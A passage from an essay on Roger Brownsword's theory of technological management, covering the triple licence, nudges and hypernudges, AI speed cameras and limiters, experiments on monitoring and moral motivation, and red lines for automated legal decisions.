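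He illustrates the third group with a thought experiment by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. She imagines an ancient Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens hardly notice them. The Athenians almost never act badly, but they can't explain why their actions are good or what a good life would be. Brownsword concludes that we can't treat them as moral beings. The cause in this case is law, so rules can also leave people with too little moral thinking to do for themselves.

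Regulators have three duties, in strict order of priority. They must first protect the foundational conditions, then respect the values that define their particular community, and then seek an acceptable balance between legitimate interests. The first duty binds regulators everywhere, while the other two depend on what each community values. One community may define itself by its attachment to rules and human officials, and another may be happy with machines, provided that neither damages the foundational conditions.

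Privacy illustrates why the ranking matters. If people need some privacy to develop as agents at all, it is a foundational condition. They cannot then reasonably give it up, individually or by majority vote, except to protect a more important foundational condition. If privacy is only one interest among many, regulators may trade it against convenience or security, and the right balance may change with social habits. A community can also choose an intermediate position by making privacy one of its defining rights.

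In *Law, technology, and society*, an article based on the book, Brownsword (2020) derives from this ranking a "triple licence" for technological measures. A measure needs all three licences. It gets the commons licence if it leaves the foundational conditions intact, the community licence if it fits the community's defining values, and the social licence if it strikes an acceptable balance of interests. Brownsword expects an open public debate about that balance. People need not all think the result ideal, but it must be one a rational regulator could adopt in good faith.

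An American dispute of the 1970s shows how hard it can be to apply the test. The Department of Transportation estimated that a device that immobilised cars unless seat belts were fastened would save 7,000 lives a year and prevent 340,000 injuries. Congress rejected it. According to Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's history of car safety, which Brownsword cites, Congress regarded the car as a private space. Under the triple licence, one could argue that the device struck a good balance of interests but failed because it offended a defining value, liberty. One could also argue that 7,000 lives a year belong with the foundational conditions, which liberty of that kind could not outweigh. The ranking settles the matter only after somebody has decided whether road deaths fall under the foundational conditions. Brownsword accepts that identifying these conditions will not be mechanical or free of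 controversy.

### Does the exception cover murder?

Protection against assault is on Brownsword's list of foundational conditions. If the exception covers everything on the list, regulators may make murder impossible without worrying about complexion. But he resisted that compromise in 2006 because it removed morality's central cases.

The ranking of duties can't resolve the conflict, because physical safety and the conditions for moral judgment both belong to the top rank. Brownsword warns that a measure that protects human existence might compromise people's capacity for moral agency. His comments on privacy imply that some foundational conditions matter more than others, and his earlier remark that life has to come before moral life suggests that safety should win. The objection of 2006 would then lose its central cases, and would be a reason for regret but no longer a reason to hold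 back.

A narrower reading of the exception would preserve the objection. A community remains viable after one murder, but not after a collapse of the food supply or a general descent into violence. Regulators could then use any effective technology against threats to the community's viability, while assaults within a settled society would count as dealings between people, and the worry about complexion would still apply to them. This reading fits the way Brownsword states the exception, but it fits less well with his view that anyone who intentionally violates the conditions of human existence commits a crime against humanity itself, and not just against the person they hurt.

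Brownsword's 2019 article leans tentatively towards the narrower reading. He suggests, in what he calls a "possibly counter-intuitive" thought, that a community might keep rules and human officials for the core of the criminal law, even where machines could do the job. This would leave some flexibility in applying rules that carry heavy penalties, and preserve an important area for moral development. Some communities might even count that area among the foundational conditions. But such a community would also be accepting some killings that it could have prevented, and when Brownsword assessed near-certain detection in 2006, he considered that too great a loss to accept.

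## Nudging and enforcement by AI

Suppose a town wants drivers to keep to 30 miles an hour on the road past a school. It could rely on cars that warn speeding drivers. It could install cameras with AI software that identifies nearly every speeding car and sends the driver a fine. Or it could admit only cars that can't exceed the limit. Any of these might slow the traffic, but they leave drivers with different choices and different reasons for choosing.

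A driver who hears a warning can still speed, and will probably get away with it. If she slows down, she may have remembered the children, or she may just want the noise to stop. With the cameras she can still speed, but she will almost certainly be fined, so her fear of the fine may crowd out her concern for the children. In the speed-limited car she cannot break the limit, so she never decides to keep to it, whether from concern for the children or fear of a fine. She still has other moral choices on the same drive, such as whether to look at her phone, pass a cyclist too closely, or do 29 miles an hour through a crowd leaving the school gate.

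European Union law relies mostly on warnings to discourage speeding. Since July 2024 all new cars sold there must have intelligent speed assistance, which works out the local limit from a camera or a digital map and alerts a driver who exceeds it. Manufacturers can choose a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or a control that cuts engine power. The driver can override the system by pressing the pedal harder, or switch it off until the next time the car starts. The EU is stricter with lorries and coaches, which must have limiters that hold them to 90 and 100 kilometres an hour respectively, but their drivers can still break lower limits, such as in a 30-kilometre-an-hour zone.

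### Steering drivers without stopping them

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. They meant any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes what they do, without forbidding any option or much altering their financial incentives. In one of their examples, the city of Chicago painted white stripes across Lake Shore Drive before a dangerous bend. The stripes get closer together near the bend, so drivers feel they are speeding up, and they brake.

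Nudges are a hard case for Brownsword because they seem to fit one of his definitions but not another. In 2005 he counted as code any strategy that bypasses practical reason, which the stripes seem to do. His later definition of technological management requires a design to exclude an action or a person, which the stripes do not do. The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt also bases her main distinction on exclusion. As Ződi and Bódig explain, she holds that technology merely regulates conduct when it nudges people and leaves them free to act otherwise, but becomes "constitutive" of their conduct when it rules out disobedience.

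A distinction based only on whether a technology rules out wrongdoing groups the stripes with an ordinary speed limit, which seems wrong. The driver who brakes could have kept going, so she has the option of doing wrong that Brownsword's moral argument requires. But her braking doesn't result from judging that she should brake. If most good driving happened this way, people could still do wrong, but they would seldom do right for the right reason.

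Other nudges work by giving people something to consider. A chime alerts the driver that she is over the limit and leaves her to think about it. Lucy mentions signs reading "Kids Play Here!", which give drivers a moral reason to slow down. A driver who knows she gets careless can also use a nudge to act on her own judgment, by leaving the warning on. But EU cars turn it back on by default, so she is hard to tell apart from a driver who can't be bothered to switch it off. Whether a nudge gives people something to consider is the distinction that matters for Brownsword's purposes, and the usual definition of a nudge doesn't include it.

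*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) describes how data analysis makes nudges more powerful. A cafeteria that puts the salad in front of the lasagne shows every customer the same display. A hypernudge uses networked software to track how each person responds and keep adjusting what she sees. For instance, a navigation app might detect that one driver slows down after a message about children and another after a message about his insurance premium, and send each message when the driver is most likely to respond. Both drivers could ignore the messages, but neither would know why that message had appeared, and they would struggle to debate the policy together because they would have seen different messages.

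In *Hypernudge*, Yeung argues that telling individuals about these techniques and getting their consent doesn't settle whether the techniques are legitimate. She also worries about what happens to democracy if firms keep using them for profit without effective limits. Consent is especially weak when the software keeps learning, because a driver who accepts an app's terms when she installs it can't know what it will later infer about her.

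Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An app that tricked drivers into slowing down near a school would probably fall outside the ban, since it would be preventing harm. Brownsword's worry would still apply to the app, because he is concerned about such techniques even when nobody intends or suffers harm.

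### Fines from AI cameras

Brownsword objected to near-certain detection in 2006 because he predicted that people who are sure of punishment will stop acting on moral reasons. Brownsword (2024), in *Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma*, retells the golf club story and cites some evidence for part of that prediction. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price, as some golfers did.

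In the new version of the story, the club also tries cameras. They miss parts of the course, and old Joe, who watches the monitors, will look away in exchange for a couple of beers. The cameras also catch members cheating at golf, which was not their purpose. Some members complain that the cameras corrode trust, and the club eventually votes to remove them. AI could fill the gaps in coverage and replace Joe, but it would not address the complaint about trust and would probably catch more of what the club wasn't looking for.

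Falk and Kosfeld tested the effect of distrust directly in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired students in a game where one player, the agent, had 120 points and the other, the principal, had none. Every point the agent gave up was worth two to the principal. Before the agent decided, the principal could leave the amount to the agent or insist on a minimum. When the principal could impose a minimum of 10, agents gave an average of 23 points if left free and 17.5 if the minimum was imposed. When the possible minimum was 5, the averages were about 25 and 12. A minimum of 20 made little difference to the average, presumably because it forced the least generous agents to give more while the generous ones gave less.

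So weak control made things worse, and strong control made little overall difference. This makes it hard to settle the question by watching traffic, because near-certain fines are strong control. They could improve driving while weakening drivers' concern for other people, and nobody would notice that loss until the cameras failed.

Later results make the effect look smaller. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment four times and reported in 2012 that agents did react badly to control, but usually not enough to cancel out the principal's gain from it. Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10. Agents gave more than when the principal had chosen to impose it, which suggests that they resented the principal's distrust more than the loss of options. A speed limiter in every car singles nobody out, so it may damage goodwill less than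 a camera on a particular street.

Experiments on monitoring at work come closer to Brownsword's concern with moral responsibility. In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel and colleagues gave 200 American workers tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half of them they were under electronic surveillance. The monitored workers cheated more and were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Schlund and Zitek (2024) found that participants felt less autonomous and more inclined to resist when they were monitored by algorithms rather than by people.

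Handing a task to a machine may weaken honesty too. Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were when they could instead give an AI system a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. The owner of a self-driving car with a "hurry" setting might similarly find it easier to endanger pedestrians than if she were driving.

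These experiments give Brownsword's prediction some support, but they last minutes or weeks and involve small sums. None shows what happens to drivers after ten years of cameras. Enforcement can also coincide with stronger moral attitudes. In Britain, drink-driving became shameful during the decades when police were breath-testing drivers, and many people who would never do it now would say this is because it endangers others.

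### Cars that cannot speed

Lucy explains why the limiter is so hard to resist. It saves lives and avoids the cost of court cases over crashes. It also looks like another product improvement, after seat-belt reminders and train doors that passengers can't open between stations, so anyone who raises a question about human agency seems to be exaggerating a minor issue. Lucy thinks the question deserves an answer anyway, because each step looks as harmless as the last.

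Ződi and Bódig think that he and Brownsword exaggerate how far such designs depart from law. When a car can't speed, the rules apply instead to the people who design, sell and inspect it. A carmaker can still disobey, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. Ződi and Bódig therefore reject Brownsword's description of technological management as "non-normative". They think every regulatory environment guides some people by norms and simply constrains others, and that the law's basic character would change only if nobody were responsible for what the technology did to people.

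Ződi and Bódig add that the contrast looks sharp because legal theorists take contract, property and crime as their model of law. In those fields people decide for themselves how to comply, and courts deal with violations afterwards. But modern states also issue huge numbers of technical rules, such as safety standards for buildings and vehicles, which control conduct in advance and leave much less to the individual. Code resembles these rules and usually depends on them. They therefore expect the balance between different kinds of legal control to shift, but don't expect code to replace law.

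They are probably right about law, and the EU's speed-assistance rules, which are addressed to manufacturers, fit their account well. But Brownsword can accept all of this and still worry, because if the duty to prevent speeding passes from millions of drivers to a few thousand engineers and officials, the drivers lose the chance to do right for the right reason, which the engineers still have.

### Counting what people can do

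In Lucy's larger thought experiment, where technology takes over much of private law, AI would also replace surgeons, accountants and building inspectors. Lucy expects human agency to shrink. He considers the hope that people would find better things to decide, and the reply that agency would merely move to the machines, so that the total stayed the same.

He can't dismiss this by denying that machines are agents, because his definition of agency is broad enough to cover many animals, and Hildebrandt extends a similar definition to software, including a program that turns on the heating when the temperature drops. He also doesn't equate agency with autonomy, which he understands, following Frankfurt, as the ability to step back from one's desires and decide which to act on. A driver who speeds whenever she feels like it is an agent, even if she never asks herself whether she wants to be that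 sort of driver.

Lucy answers that human beings, and quite possibly many animals, matter for their own sake, while machines matter only because they are useful. He traces the difference to a capacity such as setting one's own ends. So something is lost when agency moves from people to machines, even if the total amount of agency stays the same. This argument depends on AI systems lacking that capacity, which Lucy largely takes for granted when he classes them as tools.

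Anyone who speaks of a total amount of agency also assumes that agency can be measured. Lucy defends this assumption with a method that the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter devised for measuring freedom. They list the kinds of action that a person is either free or unfree to perform, and calculate what fraction she is free to perform. Carter avoids counting one action many times by treating a bodily movement and its foreseeable results as a single action. For example, someone who tenses a finger, pulls a trigger, kills a gunman and saves four hostages has acted once. The method also leaves out combinations of actions that can't occur together.

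In an example Lucy adapts from Carter, Ann can walk down a street, take and drink a glass of orange juice from a neighbour's premises, and walk away. Ben can do the same, except that a geofence, a digitally controlled boundary, stops him from taking the juice. Ann can perform all three actions and Ben only two, so their scores are 1 and 2/3. Lucy concludes that Ann has more freedom than Ben and one more opportunity for agency.

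The count measures agency in general but misses the part Brownsword cares about most. If the neighbour hasn't offered the juice, taking it is theft, and Ben's moral loss is the chance to leave it alone because it isn't his. Carter's method counts only events with a definite place and time, so it excludes refraining from an action, and Lucy acknowledges that some agency therefore goes unmeasured. On a road with speed limiters, the method would count the loss of drivers' ability to speed but not the loss of their decisions not to speed.

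Lucy admits that counting actions would be very difficult in a real society, and mentions indexes of human freedom as a possible substitute. He also notes the irony that actions would be easiest to count in a society that monitored everyone's every movement. In *Agency in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Lucy returns to the choice between rule-based and AI-run private law and finds few grounds for optimism about the change.

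### Red lines

Brownsword's recent work is more about what real communities will tolerate than about an imagined society. His "governance dilemma" of 2024 is that people are unhappy with law because it depends on fallible humans, yet they want humans to stay in charge. Speeding is one of the easier offences to hand to a machine, because in England a driver can be guilty of it without meaning to speed. Brownsword suggests that people who already accept fines without proof of intent might accept an AI system that imposes them. He doubts that AI could as easily establish the intention or recklessness that serious crimes require.

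Courts have tried to ensure that machines only assist human decision-makers. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a judge to consider a computer program's estimate of an offender's risk of reoffending, but not to rely on it for the sentence. Brownsword wonders whether judges can consider such estimates without relying on them in practice. A camera operator who approves thousands of AI-generated fines a day would find it even harder to avoid relying on the AI.

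In early 2025, Brownsword predicted that communities would try to draw two red lines, one limiting decisions made without human beings and the other limiting how far design could replace rules. The EU's data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, although it makes exceptions, for example where another law authorises the decision and protects the person concerned. Brownsword thinks bad experiences could help the first line hold for some time. He mentions the scandals in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and in Australia, where an automated scheme demanded welfare repayments that people didn't owe.

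A community might draw its line because human control is one of its fundamental values, or only because most people currently prefer it. Preferences are easier to change than fundamental values. Brownsword's "best guess" is that the argument will never end, and that people will constantly review and renegotiate the lines. He expects technological management to spread more easily online than in physical places, where it is harder to build.

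His 2024 article gives two reasons to think that people will come to accept more technological control. The first is habit. Airport passengers are used to gates that open only for a valid boarding pass, and may no longer think of objecting. Brownsword accepts that they may tolerate the loss of choice for the sake of safety. The second is that the limits people now set may mostly reflect what machines can't yet do reliably. If so, better technology will remove the objection. For example, a town might reject speed limiters because they sometimes misread road signs, without having decided whether drivers ought to be able to speed.
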